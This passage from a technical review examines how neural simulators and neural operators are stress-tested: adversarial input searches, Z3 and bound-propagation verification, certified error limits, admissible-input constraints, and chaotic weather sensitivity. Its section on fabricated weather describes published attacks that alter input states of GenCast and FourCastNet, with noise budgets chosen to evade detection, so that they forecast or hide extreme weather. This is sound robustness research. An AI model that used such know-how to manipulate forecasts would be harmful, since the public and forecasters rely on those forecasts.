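Gradient ascent needs access to the network's weights, and both the network and the violation must have useful derivatives. Differential evolution can work without seeing inside the program, and it can handle a violation that changes in jumps (such as the number of negative cells) and choices such as which input to change. However, it needs more runs of the network, up to 6,000 for k = 1 and 60,000 for k = 10.

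Roy and colleagues describe the time per search as comparable for the two methods, but gradient ascent was generally faster in their measurements. It took about 4 to 5 seconds on three of the networks and 52 seconds on the fourth, while differential evolution took 30 seconds to 5 minutes. The difference would be much greater if the search could change every input at once. Limiting it to k inputs leaves at most 20 unknown numbers, while a full 256 × 256 grid has 65,536. A population of candidates could explore very little of that larger space, but one backpropagation would still give the slope in every direction.

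### Four networks for a heat exchanger

The networks that Roy and colleagues tested predict the flow through a heated channel. The inputs are the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature and the heat flux at 100 positions along the wall. The outputs are the pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 points. All four networks trained on the same 1,236 simulations:

- **MIMONet** joins its encodings of the inputs and the location end to end.
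- **NOMAD** multiplies them together.
- **S-DeepONet** reads the heat fluxes one after another with a recurrent network.
- **POD-DeepONet** adds up 32 fixed patterns for each output field and predicts only their weights.

Another 310 simulations served as test inputs. The search could replace an input with any value within one standard deviation of the training mean, which is 4.25 to 4.77 m/s for the inlet velocity. The table gives the percentage of test inputs for which the search raised the score (which Roy and colleagues call the error) above each threshold.

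| Threshold | Network | 1 input changed | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | MIMONet | 55.8 | 67.4 | 73.8 | 91.7 |
| 20% | NOMAD | 54.2 | 80.9 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 20% | S-DeepONet | 51.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | POD-DeepONet | 71.3 | 73.6 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| 30% | MIMONet | 9.4 | 13.1 | 22.6 | 36.1 |
| 30% | NOMAD | 8.6 | 22.6 | 47.7 | 62.3 |
| 30% | S-DeepONet | 17.1 | 94.5 | 100 | 100 |
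| 30% | POD-DeepONet | 24.5 | 25.2 | 28.4 | 29.6 |
| 40% | MIMONet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | NOMAD | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 17.1 |
| 40% | S-DeepONet | 0 | 77.7 | 93.5 | 99.0 |
| 40% | POD-DeepONet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 10%, the search succeeded on every input, except that NOMAD's rate was 87% with one change.

As a control, Roy and colleagues made random changes within the same limits, 50 for each test input. At the 30% threshold, these succeeded at most 8.7% of the time. For S-DeepONet with three changes, the rate was 1.0%, compared with 94.5% for the search. The search is clearly much better than 50 random attempts, but it ran the network up to thousands of times per input. A fairer control would have given random sampling the same number of runs. A random choice of one input also picks the inlet velocity or temperature only about 2% of the time, yet on every network except S-DeepONet,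 all the successful single changes were to one of those two.

The comparison with gradient ascent gave mixed results. At the 30% threshold, differential evolution succeeded on 34% of inputs for POD-DeepONet and gradient ascent on 0 to 6%. For S-DeepONet with three changes, the rates were 94% and 6%. Gradient ascent did better on NOMAD with ten changes, at 82% compared with 66%, and the two methods tied on MIMONet at 36%. (The rates for differential evolution differ from those in the table, probably because this comparison used fewer inputs.)

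Roy and colleagues blame poor gradients in some of the networks. The settings of the gradient search may also be at fault. On POD-DeepONet, the search's success rate fell from 6% to 0% when the limit rose from one changed input to three. A search that may change three inputs can also change just one, so it must have missed available solutions.

### How many inputs matter

To explain the differences between the networks, Roy and colleagues define an "effective perturbation dimension". Let sᵢ be the sensitivity of the whole predicted field to input i, that is, the size of ∂N/∂aᵢ. Then

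d_eff = (Σ sᵢ)² / Σ sᵢ²

d_eff equals 1 if only one input has any effect, and it equals the number of inputs if they all have the same effect. For a perfect network on the ring, every cell has the same sensitivity, 0.905, so d_eff is 4. Roy and colleagues prove that the largest single sensitivity is at least 1/√d_eff times √(Σ sᵢ²), so when d_eff is low, changing one input achieves much of what changing all of them could.

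| Network | d_eff | Mean sensitivity per input |
|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 0.0003 |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 0.0008 |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 0.0022 |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 0.0023 |

They conclude that vulnerability depends on both the concentration and the magnitude of sensitivity, and that POD-DeepONet is protected by its low sensitivity, which results from its 32 fixed patterns. But the low mean is misleading, because nearly all of the sensitivity belongs to a single input. That input's sensitivity is about 102 times the mean of 0.0003, or 0.03. This fits the results well. At the 30% threshold, attacks that changed one input succeeded most often against POD-DeepONet, and changing ten inputs hardly raised the success rate because the other inputs have almost no effect.

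The real heat exchanger also has an effective dimension. If its flow depends mainly on the inlet velocity, the correct value is near 1, not 32. Roy and colleagues did not calculate d_eff for the solver.

### Were the predictions wrong?

The success rates have the same weakness. The score that Roy and colleagues maximize is

‖N(a + δ) − N(a)‖ / ‖N(a)‖

which compares the network with its own original prediction. Their maximum "errors" of 37 to 63% are therefore distances between two predictions by the same network, and nobody knows how far either the search or the physics accounts for them. Reducing the inlet velocity from 5 to 4.25 m/s should lower the velocities in the channel by roughly 15%, and a perfect network would count as failing at the 10% threshold.

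They also prove that as a network approaches the true solution, its score under this measure approaches a fixed positive number. They interpret this as a conflict between accuracy and robustness, but it is better understood as a problem with the measure, because the true solution changes when its inputs change and an accurate prediction should change with it.

Still, some of the predictions must have been wrong. The two networks had almost the same average error on the test set, but the search changed S-DeepONet's prediction by up to 62.8% and MIMONet's by no more than 38.3%. If the search came close to the largest change possible for MIMONet, the networks must differ by at least about 20% at S-DeepONet's worst input, and at least one of them must be wrong there by 10% or more.

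The training data may explain this. The heat flux in every simulation follows half a sine wave along the wall, and only its height varies, so the 100 values always rise and fall together and a network can't learn what any one of them does. S-DeepONet depends heavily on the last few positions, where the sine wave is near zero, and the search could raise the flux there to at least 6,285 W/m². By Roy and colleagues' own description, these changed inputs fall outside the range spanned by the training data, although they maintain that the inputs stay within it.

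A solver run takes 45 to 90 minutes, so using the solver throughout the search would have been impractical, but checking 50 of the inputs found would have taken 38 to 75 hours. Checking a conservation law would have taken even less time. The simulations treat the fluid as incompressible, so the volume flowing through every cross-section of the channel must equal the inflow, whatever the heat flux. A search could have maximized the violation of that balance, and any large one would have been a definite error.

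### Hand-designed stress tests

Another way to look for failures is for a person to choose the difficult conditions. Shikhman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families*, tested an FNO, a DeepONet-style network and a convolutional neural operator (CNO), which applies local filters at several scales. There were five equations and 50 training runs for each combination, making 750 models. The tests changed the equation's parameters, the boundary or final conditions, the grid resolution, the length of the rollout, and the input itself through small perturbations. For each test, the degradation factor is

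D = worst error under stress / ordinary test error

The FNO had the lowest ordinary error on all five equations but was not always the most robust. On Poisson's equation, which describes steady fields such as the electric potential around charges, it degraded more than the others when inputs were perturbed or the resolution changed. The CNO had the highest ordinary error on that equation but stayed stable. On the Black–Scholes equation for option prices, the DeepONet-style network had the highest ordinary error but was the most robust, and the CNO failed badly on new types of option. All three degraded substantially in long Navier–Stokes rollouts.

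The degradation factor is a ratio, so it penalizes networks whose ordinary error is low. A network whose error rises from 1% to 8% under stress gets a factor of 8, and one whose error rises from 10% to 20% gets a factor of 2, although the first is still more accurate. Partly for this reason, Shikhman reports the ordinary errors alongside the factors.

Hand-designed tests are easier to interpret than automated searches, and they cover changes that a search around one input would never make, such as doubling the grid resolution. They also limit the number of solver runs, because the same fixed set of conditions is used for every model. But they can find only the failures that their designer thought to look for. Varying the height of the sine wave would not have revealed S-DeepONet's dependence on the end of the heat-flux profile, which an automated search found without anyone having to suspect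 it first. An automated search can also miss the worst input, though, and proving that no worse input exists takes an exhaustive method.

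## Searching exhaustively with a constraint solver

A constraint solver is a program that takes a set of conditions on unknown numbers and either finds numbers that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. In a test of a neural simulator, the unknowns are the input values. The conditions are that the input is admissible, that the output is what the network computes from that input, and that the output violates a physical law. Any solution is a counterexample, meaning an input for which the network violates the law. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the network obeys the law on every admissible input. If the solver runs out of time, the test doesn't show whether a counterexample exists.

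Such a proof can be short. Suppose a network for the ring of four cells predicts 0.9 times each cell's concentration minus 0.02 times that of the next cell. Admissible concentrations lie between 0.1 and 5, and neighboring cells differ by at most 3.75. If a cell holds u, the next one holds at most u + 3.75, so the prediction is at least

0.9u − 0.02(u + 3.75) = 0.88u − 0.075

Since u is at least 0.1, this is at least 0.013, and no prediction can be negative. If the network instead subtracted 0.03 times the next cell, the input (0.1, 3.85, 0.1, 0.1) would be a counterexample, because the prediction for the first cell would be about −0.026.

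### An FNO layer as a matrix

Baheri and Laguna Peralta applied this method to FNOs with Z3, a general-purpose solver. They used its linear arithmetic, which allows only sums, multiplication by constants and if-then-else choices. This is enough to express how an FNO layer splits a field into waves, applies learned weights to them and converts them back into a field. Each wave's strength is a weighted sum of the cell values, the learned weights are constants after training, and the conversion back is another weighted sum. On a fixed grid, the three steps therefore amount to multiplying the input by one fixed matrix.

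Baheri and Laguna Peralta build this matrix one column at a time, by giving the layer an input that is 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. Suppose a layer on the ring keeps the mean, halves the longest wave and discards the shortest. For the input (1, 0, 0, 0), it returns (½, ¼, 0, ¼), which is the first column of the matrix. Each output is half the cell's own value plus a quarter of each neighbor's. For example, (1, 2, 3, 2) becomes (1.5, 2, 2.5, 2). In their tests, the matrix and the ordinary wave-based code agreed to within 10⁻¹⁵.

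A full layer then has the form

h′ = max(0, (W₁ + W₂)h + b)

where h is the layer's input, W₁ the matrix for the waves, W₂ the matrix for the pointwise transformation and b a list of constants. The function max(0, t), known as a ReLU, is the only part that is not linear, and even this is linear on each side of zero. The whole network is therefore piecewise linear. Once we know which ReLUs receive negative values, the output is a linear function of the input. Z3 can represent every ReLU exactly as an if-then-else choice, which it could not do for a smooth function such as tanh.

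### The two queries

The networks predict the advection-diffusion-reaction equation on a ring of N cells. An admissible input satisfies

0 ≤ uᵢ ≤ 5, |uᵢ₊₁ − uᵢ| ≤ 15/N, |u₁ − u_N| ≤ 15/N

The limits on differences keep the input fairly smooth. With 32 cells, for example, neighbors differ by at most 0.47.

For mass, Z3 looks for an admissible input u with

M(f(u)) − M(u) > 0.05

where f is the network and M is the mean concentration. The networks don't receive the speed, diffusion strength or decay rate as inputs. Their training data paired each starting state with randomly drawn values of all three, so a starting state alone doesn't determine the correct final mass. But the mass can never rise, whatever the values. The query is one-sided, so a network that wrongly loses all of the substance would pass.

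For positivity, the lower limit on uᵢ rises to 0.1, and Z3 looks for an input that makes at least one predicted concentration negative.

### Results on ten small networks

Six of the ten networks have one layer and no ReLUs, so they are linear. The other four have two layers with ReLUs. The grids have 8, 16 or 32 cells.

| Query | Networks | Proofs | Counterexamples | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
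| Mass | 6 linear | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Mass | 4 with ReLUs | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Positivity | 6 linear | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Positivity | 4 with ReLUs | 0 | 1 | 3 |

In the counterexamples to mass conservation, the mean rose by between 0.12 and 0.64, and Z3 found each counterexample in less than ten seconds. The positivity proofs took 0.1 seconds for a network with 8 cells and 2.3 seconds for one with 16.

Gradient search, which takes less compute than Z3, had already found negative predictions on all four ReLU networks, ranging from −0.088 to −0.577. Z3 therefore could not have proved that none existed in the three cases where it timed out. Its only counterexample among these networks reached −0.063.

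For mass, Z3 found the worst violation on seven of the ten networks. Its violations were up to 1.6 times as large as those from the gradient search and up to 2.5 times as large as the worst among 5,000 random inputs. On the other three networks, another method found a larger violation. This can happen because Z3 may return any input that produces a rise above 0.05. To find the true maximum, a user would have to raise the threshold until Z3 proved that no input exceeds it.

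The comparison probably overstates Z3's advantage over gradient search. That advantage was clearest on the linear networks, where the rise in mass is a linear function of the input. A gradient search has no local peaks to get stuck on there, so it should reach the same maximum. The gradient search in this experiment estimated slopes by finite differences and took 100 steps from each of ten starting points. Baheri and Laguna Peralta acknowledge that a search with backpropagation and a better optimizer would be a stronger competitor.

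The networks are also far from typical. They have only 85 to 117 parameters, and their hidden layers were never trained. The final layer was fitted by least squares on 500 examples. All ten can create mass, but this is weak evidence of how often a normally trained FNO would do so.

### The cost of exactness

If a network stores H numbers for each of its N cells, the matrix for one layer has (NH)² entries, so doubling either N or H quadruples its size. With 32 cells and H = 2, the matrix has 4,096 entries. With 128 cells and H = 32, which Baheri and Laguna Peralta consider far beyond Z3's practical range, it has about 17 million. With a 256 × 256 grid and the same H, it would have more than 4 trillion.

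Each ReLU also doubles the number of cases. A layer with 8 cells and a width of 2 has 16 ReLUs and up to 65,536 combinations, and doubling the grid to 16 cells raises this to about 4.3 billion. Z3 can often rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. It must rule out every combination to prove that no counterexample exists, but it can stop early if it finds one.

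Baheri and Laguna Peralta also tried a smaller "frozen" encoding, which runs the wave part of each layer on one reference input and then treats the result as a constant. The number of terms grows in proportion to N instead of N², but Z3 is no longer analyzing the same network. If we freeze the smoothing layer on the ring at (1, 2, 3, 2), it returns (1.5, 2, 2.5, 2) for every input, even for 0.1 in every cell, where the real layer returns 0.1 everywhere. A constant that is too high could make Z3 miss a negative prediction.

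With this encoding, Z3 handled eight networks with up to 64 cells and 3,249 parameters. It proved positivity for all eight frozen versions in at most 2.2 seconds each, but these proofs don't carry over to the original networks. Counterexamples are still useful because anyone can check them by running the original network. For mass, Z3 found counterexamples for four networks and timed out on the other four. Three of the counterexamples exceeded the threshold on the original networks, raising the mass by 0.25 to 0.63, but the fourth raised it by only 0.02.

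### Bound propagation

Neural network verifiers avoid much of this case-by-case work by calculating bounds instead of exact values. Interval bound propagation starts with a range for each input and works out, layer by layer, a range certain to contain each later value. In the first example on the ring, 0.9u is at least 0.09, and 0.02 times the next cell is at most 0.1, so the prediction is at least −0.01. This bound is correct but too loose to prove positivity, because it combines the lowest value of one cell with the highest value of the next, which the smoothness limit forbids.

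Splitting the inputs into two cases completes the proof. If the next cell holds at most 4.4, the prediction is at least 0.09 − 0.088 = 0.002. If the next cell holds more, the cell itself must hold at least 0.65, so the prediction is at least 0.485.

A method called CROWN gives tighter bounds by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines, which preserves information about how later values depend on the input. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines such bounds with repeated splitting and discards each part of the input domain as soon as the bounds settle the question there. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains the verifier for control engineers. DeepONets can use CROWN without changing their design, according to *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026).

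α,β-CROWN took first place in this year's verification contest, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The largest network in the contest, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but its queries concern only changes to the pixels of particular images. One benchmark is much closer to a neural simulator. Its networks, with 4,000 to 680,000 parameters, predict how to operate a power grid, and one of the properties is that the power at every node must balance to within a tolerance for all demands near a given one. The benchmark's creators chose the tolerance and the range of demands so that a simple gradient search finds no violation. The verifier then has to find one that the search missed or prove that there is none.

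Verifiers can have bugs too. The contest awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and it includes networks with hidden counterexamples to expose false proofs. *TorchLean* (2026) takes the stricter approach of using the proof assistant Lean to check that the calculated bounds imply the property.

### Between the grid points

A proof for a fixed grid covers only the values at the grid's points. Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, illustrate the problem with a layer that, like the one above, keeps the mean and halves the longest wave. They add a ripple to the input that is zero at all eight grid points but rises to 0.2 between them. The prediction computed on the grid therefore doesn't change. But when the layer is applied to the complete function, the ripple raises its output by 0.1 everywhere.

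The method calculates bounds on whole functions, including a guaranteed limit on the error of each numerical integral. The tests used FNOs with one or two Fourier layers and let the input vary by about 0.001. The best certified ranges were 1.4 to 7.5 times as wide as the ranges found by random sampling. The true ranges are at least as wide as the sampled ones, so the certified ranges overestimate them by at most those factors.

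Hsiang and colleagues also certified a weather model with 572.5 million parameters, proving that its predicted temperature for one afternoon in July 2023 stays below 47.24°C everywhere in California, including between grid points. The calculation took 3.64 hours on one GPU. The proof covers only one starting state. When the input can vary, the bounds loosen exponentially with the number of layers, so they did not try to certify the eight-layer weather model over a range of starting states.

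The size of network that can be verified depends on how many inputs the proof must cover. For a single input, it can have hundreds of millions of parameters, but for a narrow range of inputs, only one or two Fourier layers. Baheri and Laguna Peralta's positivity proofs cover a much wider range, with concentrations from 0.1 to 5, but only for linear networks with about a hundred parameters. Hsiang and colleagues leave conservation laws to future work.

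### Certified limits on the error

Bound propagation can also limit the residual, as Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023) showed for physics-informed networks in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*. For some equations, a further formula converts this into a limit on the error, with no need for the correct solution. For the Poisson equation −u″ = a on a line of length L with fixed end values, it is

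largest error ≤ (L²/8) × largest residual + largest error at the ends

Hsiang and colleagues applied such formulas to their FNOs, using one fixed input for each equation. The last row of the table uses a root-mean-square error instead of the largest error.

| Equation | Actual error | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson, one dimension | 0.0031 | 0.016 |
| Poisson, two dimensions | 0.0049 | 0.37 |
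| Helmholtz | 0.00070 | 18 |
| Burgers | 0.0024 | 1.0 |

The bounds on the residuals were tight, so nearly all of the slack comes from converting them into bounds on the error. The Helmholtz equation describes waves, and this example is close to resonance, where a small residual could accompany a huge error. The conversion formula has to cover this case, even though it did not occur here.

The limits can be much closer to the actual error. In *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026) certified small networks that each represent one solution. For the two-dimensional Poisson, wave, Allen–Cahn and elasticity equations, the limits were about 1.5 to 2.2 times the measured errors. For the Van der Pol oscillator, however, the limit was about 50 times the error in the easiest case and up to 190 times in the hardest.

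In *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, Dovelos (2026) checks individual predictions without looking inside the network. The test problem is to find the electrical impedance of an electrode in heart tissue. The network must supply a voltage field with the correct boundary values and a current field that conserves charge exactly. The energy of the voltage field then gives a lower limit on the impedance, and the energy of the current field gives an upper limit. Obeying the conservation law exactly therefore makes it possible to bound errors as well as expose them.

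For a small network that predicts the weights of twelve fixed patterns for each field, the two limits differed by at most 0.002% within the training range and by 0.3 to 25% outside it. For an FNO with 2.6 million parameters, the limits were also valid, but the gap between them was at least a thousand times the impedance. The FNO's voltages looked accurate, with a median error of 0.36 millivolts in a one-volt field on one test input. But small differences in error between very closely spaced grid points created large false electric fields, and the impedance calculated from the voltages was 98 to 99% too low.

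## Which inputs the search may use

A search for bad predictions needs a set A of admissible inputs. Each input must be physically possible, and the invariant must apply to it. For example, water can flow round a ring, but a reflection test that leaves the current unchanged does not apply to this flow, because its mirror image runs the other way.

The search finds violations on states that could never occur if A, the set of allowed inputs, is too wide, and it misses real failures if A is too narrow. Nobody can write down the exact set for a system as complicated as the atmosphere, so testers use approximations, each of which includes some impossible states and leaves out some possible ones.

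### Enforcing admissibility

Simple bounds keep each input value between a minimum and a maximum. Clipping enforces these bounds with little computation, but the bounds don't restrict which values can occur together. Roy and colleagues' search could therefore reach heat-flux profiles unlike any in the training data.

Limiting the slope or the spectrum of an input rules out jagged inputs. A slope limit restricts the difference between neighboring points, as in Baheri and Laguna Peralta's queries, and a spectral limit restricts how much of the field can be short waves.

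On a domain with edges, the starting state also has to fit the boundary conditions. If a metal rod of length L starts with temperature u₀(x) and a bath keeps its left end at temperature b(t), continuity requires u₀(0) = b(0). For the solution to be smooth from the start, the heat equation also requires b′(0) = D u₀″(0). A search can preserve the end values by multiplying each change to u₀ by x(L − x), which is zero at both ends. Multiplying by the cube of this factor instead preserves the second condition too.

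Balance conditions link different variables. Away from the equator, large-scale winds depend closely on the pressure pattern:

u = −(g/f) ∂Z/∂y,  v = (g/f) ∂Z/∂x

Here u and v are the eastward and northward winds, Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, g is gravity and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. A search can choose a change in Z and calculate the matching change in wind. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Bülte and colleagues on Pangu-Weather, Huawei's forecasting network. Random changes that preserved such balances gave better ensemble forecasts than unstructured noise, although the ensembles still underestimated the uncertainty.

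A learned generator is a network G that turns a list of numbers z into a realistic state, and the search varies z instead of the state. Yang and colleagues' second network confined their search in a similar way. But if the generator and the simulator learned from the same data, the search stays among states where the simulator is likely to be most accurate.

The last option is to charge for unlikely inputs instead of forbidding them. The search then maximizes

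V(a) − λC(a)

where λ sets the price and the cost C(a) is usually −log p(a), with p(a) the estimated probability of the state. For molecules, the cost can be the energy, because high-energy shapes are rare.

| Constraint | Wrongly lets in | Wrongly keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | A jagged field in which every value is ordinary | A record heat wave, if the bounds come from past data |
| Slope or spectrum | A smooth warm patch with no matching change in pressure | A shock wave or a sharp weather front |
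| Boundary compatibility | An impossible interior state that fits the edges | A hot rod just dropped into ice water |
| Balance | A jet stream ten times too strong, with matching pressure | Thunderstorms, which are not in balance |
| Learned generator | States that the generator produces by mistake | Storms unlike any in its training data |
| Probability or energy cost | Slightly negative humidity, if the estimated distribution allows it | Real but very rare events |

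Correcting an input to satisfy one constraint can violate another. Suppose a search step on the ring of four cells gives (−0.4, 2, 4.4, 2), and admissible inputs have a total of 8 and no negative cells. Clipping the first cell to zero raises the total to 8.4. Subtracting 0.1 from every cell restores the total but makes the first cell negative again. The search has to repeat the two corrections until both conditions hold, which leads to about (0, 1.87, 4.27, 1.87).

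### Small changes and possible changes

Many searches limit only the norm of the change, meaning its overall size, but size doesn't determine whether the new state is physically possible. On the ring, lowering an empty cell to −0.001 is a tiny change that produces an impossible state. A current routinely moves a lump of substance to the next cell, turning (0, 0, 8, 0) into (0, 0, 0, 8), yet the distance between these states is 11.3. Spreading the lump evenly over the ring gives a distance of only 6.9.

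The same thing happens in weather data. About 5.5 km up, raising Z by 10 meters at one point changes Z there by less than 0.2%, but at middle latitudes it changes the balanced wind between that point and one 100 km away by about 10 m/s. A search that raises Z without changing the wind therefore creates an unbalanced state, and the real atmosphere would send out ripples called gravity waves until it was back in balance.

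A penalty based on probability can account for such links. Suppose errors in two neighboring temperatures each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. For a Gaussian distribution, the penalty for a change δ is ½ δᵀB⁻¹δ, where B is the covariance matrix. The penalty is 0.53 for raising both temperatures by 1 and 10 for raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1, although both changes have the same norm.

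### True and learned sensitivity

Weather is the hard case because the atmosphere is chaotic, so a network that did not amplify small differences would be wrong. Let N be the network and S the true system, and compare their responses to the same change:

R_N = N(a + δ) − N(a),  R_S = S(a + δ) − S(a)

Subtracting one from the other gives

R_N − R_S = [N(a + δ) − S(a + δ)] − [N(a) − S(a)]

The right side is the change in the network's error, so a large response is a fault only if the true system would respond differently, and a small response can be a fault for the same reason. Nobody can rerun the real atmosphere from a slightly different state, so in practice a physics-based model has to stand in for S.

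### Fabricated weather

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes an attack on GenCast, a Google diffusion model that predicts global weather in 12-hour steps. The researchers changed the model's two input states to produce extreme weather over a chosen city two days later. They based their limit on the background error, which is the difference between a short-range forecast and the state that forecasters estimate once new observations arrive. For each variable, the change had to average zero and could increase the noise by at most 0.25% of the background error's standard deviation. They meant the limit to keep the change smaller than the influence of a single weather satellite.

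The experiment covered 100 cities, each on a random date in 2022. The second column of the table shows the noise needed to push the forecast past a 99th-percentile extreme. The last column shows how often a statistical test would detect that noise, even if the defender knew the normal noise level exactly.

| Variable | Noise needed for an extreme | Average change at 0.25% | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
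| Wind speed | about 0.08% | +30.7 m/s | 3.07% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | +24.6°C | 2.96% |
| Rain in 12 hours | under 0.05% | +221 mm | 0.20% |

The attack could also hide real events. In one case, it moved the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans.

The percentages probably make the changes look smaller than they were. The variances of independent errors add, so a change of 5% of the background error raises the total variance by only 0.25%. If the limit refers to total noise, the change itself could be 5 to 7% of the background error. The detection results support this reading, because the test caught 46% of the temperature changes made by a rival method that needed less than 0.25% on average. A change of 0.25% of the background error would raise the variance by only six parts in a million, which no test on about five million values could detect.

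Even so, a 12-hour average wind increase of 30.7 m/s, across cities that include inland ones such as Leipzig, is hard to believe as a real response. Imgrund and colleagues did not run the changed states through a physics-based model, so R_S is unknown. They discuss using such a model to check forecasts of extreme weather, but object that a disagreement would not prove an attack, because GenCast may be the more accurate of the two. This objection applies to a forecaster who has only the altered state, but a tester also has the original and can compare how each model's forecast changes between the two states.

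Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025), in *FABLE*, tried to make the altered inputs look more like real weather. Their method uses wavelets, which split a field into coarse and fine components. For two neighboring values x₁ and x₂, these are

c_coarse = (x₁ + x₂)/√2,  c_fine = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

The search penalizes changes to the fine components less heavily. For example, changing only the fine component of (3, 2) might give (3.2, 1.8), which has the same total. To measure realism, Deng and colleagues check whether the altered input keeps the original correlations between nearby places and between successive times. All three earlier methods they examined distorted the spatial correlations in temperature data, and two also distorted the temporal ones. Putting most of the change into the fine components preserved the correlations best, but the forecast then matched the attacker's target less closely.

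Correlations are a weak test of whether a state is possible. The networks in these experiments take one variable at a time, such as temperature, so there is no balance with wind or pressure to check. Diffusion also removes fine detail fastest, so a strong network response to it would be suspicious, but confirming an error would take a solver run.

*Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines several constraints in a method called WAAPO and applies it to Nvidia's FourCastNet. The method lets the search change only chosen variables in a chosen region, and it penalizes extreme values and roughness. The search tried to make the 24-hour forecast resemble the weather expected after 120 hours. Changing only the temperature two meters above the ground brought the forecast close to this target. Changing that temperature only over South America altered the forecast there but did not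 reproduce the target pattern.

Arif and colleagues report that the changes were smaller than random noise that barely affects FourCastNet, with norms 0.565 times as large for the global attack and 0.105 times as large for the regional one. But the noise covered all 20 variables, while the global attack changed only one, so the change to that variable was about 0.565 × √20 = 2.5 times as large as the noise, or 0.76 standard deviations. That would be about 16°C, using the standard deviation of 21°C that Deng and colleagues list for this variable. The regional change was about twice as large as the noise where it applied, assuming that it too affected only temperature.

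Arif and colleagues count it as a success that wind and pressure stayed the same. This makes the change harder to notice in those fields, but it also makes the state less physically plausible, because air that much warmer is lighter and would alter the surface pressure. A physics-based model started from such a state might also give a very different forecast a day later. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can steer FourCastNet, but not that the network is more sensitive than the atmosphere.

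### Networks that react too little

Random changes can reveal the opposite fault. In 2023, Selz and Craig reported that Pangu-Weather lacks the butterfly effect in its strict sense. In a physics-based model, tiny differences grow very fast in storm clouds and then spread to larger scales, and smaller initial differences grow faster. In Pangu-Weather, differences of all sizes grew at the same slow rate. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues reproduce this result and note that Selz and Craig have since found the same fault in other designs, including GenCast.

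GenCast can react too little to random changes and still react strongly to optimized ones, because a random change to millions of values has almost no component in the few directions to which the network is most sensitive. An attack uses optimization to find those directions.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing growth to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They tested this on the Lorenz 96 system, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained on the slow variables at long intervals showed no butterfly effect. The same architecture trained on complete data amplified tiny differences rapidly, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

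Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. It has separate networks for different time steps. The 1-hour network amplifies tiny differences much faster than the 24-hour network, but its forecasts remain useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour network. Some of the extra growth is probably unphysical, because at the smallest scales the differences became larger than real weather data allow.

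They also trained networks to predict past weather from present weather. A solver run backwards blows up almost at once, because friction and mixing in reverse amplify every small error. One of the backward networks stayed useful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 for its forward counterpart. The backward network's sensitivity clearly differs from that of the full atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues nevertheless warn that a network that disagrees with a numerical model is not necessarily wrong, since it may forecast large-scale weather better by averaging over small-scale processes.

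Newer models generate an ensemble of forecasts from one starting state. Chen and colleagues compared four of them with the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble for one starting date in June 2021. At wavelengths of 4,000 km and more, the differences between a model's forecasts grew realistically. At 400 km, one model, NeuralGCM, started with differences more than ten times too small, and they did not grow. The other three started with differences already near their natural limit, so the comparison can't show whether those models would amplify smaller ones.

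### Better forecasts from altered states

Gradient searches can also make forecasts more accurate. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) looked for starting states from which Google's GraphCast would best reproduce the weather that followed. Over 732 starting times, the optimized states reduced the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average, and the forecasts kept some skill until day 33. The changes were about as large as the usual uncertainty in the starting state, so a limit on the size of changes would have allowed them.

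They argue that these states are unlikely to be adversarial inputs, partly because their search reduces the error and an attack increases it. This is not a strong argument, since the attacks on GenCast and FourCastNet also minimize a quantity, the distance to a forecast the attacker has chosen. Better evidence is that, on average, the changes to the starting states strengthen the tropical circulation, which the original weather data probably underestimate. But adding this average change to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 to 2%, so nearly all of the improvement came from changes specific to each date.

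Vonich and Hakim then gave the optimized states to Pangu-Weather. The states reduced its error at day four by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather has a finer grid and uses only one of the two optimized input states, which explains some of the difference. The rest suggests that the changes to the states partly compensated for GraphCast's own errors.

Vonich and Hakim (2026) show in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* that the improvement was ambiguous. When they left the starting state alone and fitted a small correction to GraphCast's weights for each forecast, the error at ten days fell by about as much as it had when they altered the starting state. To separate errors in the starting state from errors in the model, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather,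 and otherwise adjusted GraphCast's weights. The table gives the error reduction from altering the starting state alone, averaged over 36 dates.

| Search | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Without the referee | 79% | 14% |
| With the referee | 31% | 21% |

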